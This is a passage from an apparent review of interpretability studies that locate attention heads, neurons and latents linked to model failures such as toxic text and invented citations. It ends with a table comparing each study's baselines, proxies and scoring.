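Some interventions on attention heads have clearly reduced toxic text. *Head Pursuit* (2025) used toxic words in the answers of the open model Mistral to identify heads, then reversed the sign of their outputs. Reversing 8, 16 or 32 of these heads noticeably reduced the number of toxic answers, while reversing random heads left the number about the same or raised it. Reversing a head changes its output twice as much as switching it off, so switching the same heads off may have a smaller effect on the number of toxic answers.

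*CausalDetox* (2026) ranks attention heads by how likely each is estimated to be both necessary and sufficient for toxic text. It estimates this from recorded activations and toxicity labels, because an exact value would require knowing what the model would have written if the head had behaved differently. Activation patching can provide some of that information.

The most direct way to test a neuron suspected of causing failures is to change it, have the model produce new outputs and count the failures again. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) does this for invented references by weakening or strengthening the suspected neurons, having the model write new citations on the same topics and checking every reference.

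### How the studies compare

The table shows what each study used to score or select components. "Baseline" is the state used for the scores. If the scores don't use one, it is the state to which the researchers set the components in their main test.

| Study | Components | Baseline | Proxy | Was the proxy the failure? | Share or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Latents | Model before the bad training | Rise in activation | No | Ranking |
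| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Latents | Average activation | Log-probability of failing versus acceptable completions | No, but close | Ranking |
| *One Risk Down, Another Up* | Neurons | Zero | Probability of one word | No | Ranking by removal effect |
| Levin and colleagues | Filters | Zero, in the removal test | Loss on the correct label | A smooth version of it | Ranking |
| Tan and colleagues | Input tokens and residual-stream states | Zero, in effect | Gap between a wrong and a right token | Only for selected failures | Approximate shares of one gap, not of total risk |
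| Zhao and colleagues | Transcoder latents | Zero, in the example | The model's chosen output | No | Neither; a classifier used the pattern |
| Cavus and colleagues | Neurons | Zero, in the removal test | Whether answers were false | Yes | Selection only |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Neurons | None | Whether answers were false | Yes | Selection only |
| Basu and colleagues | Latents | Average in detected cases | Whether a case was dangerous | No | Ranking |
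| *Head Pursuit* | Heads | Reversed output | Link to toxic words | No | Selection only |
| *CausalDetox* | Heads | None | Whether text was toxic | Yes | Ranking |

The language-model studies that use gradients score a proxy for failure, while those that start from labelled failures choose components by their association with those failures. Neuron Shapley avoids both problems, but Ghorbani and Zou applied it to image classifiers. The Matryoshka method of Arora and colleagues works on language models but produces only a ranking.
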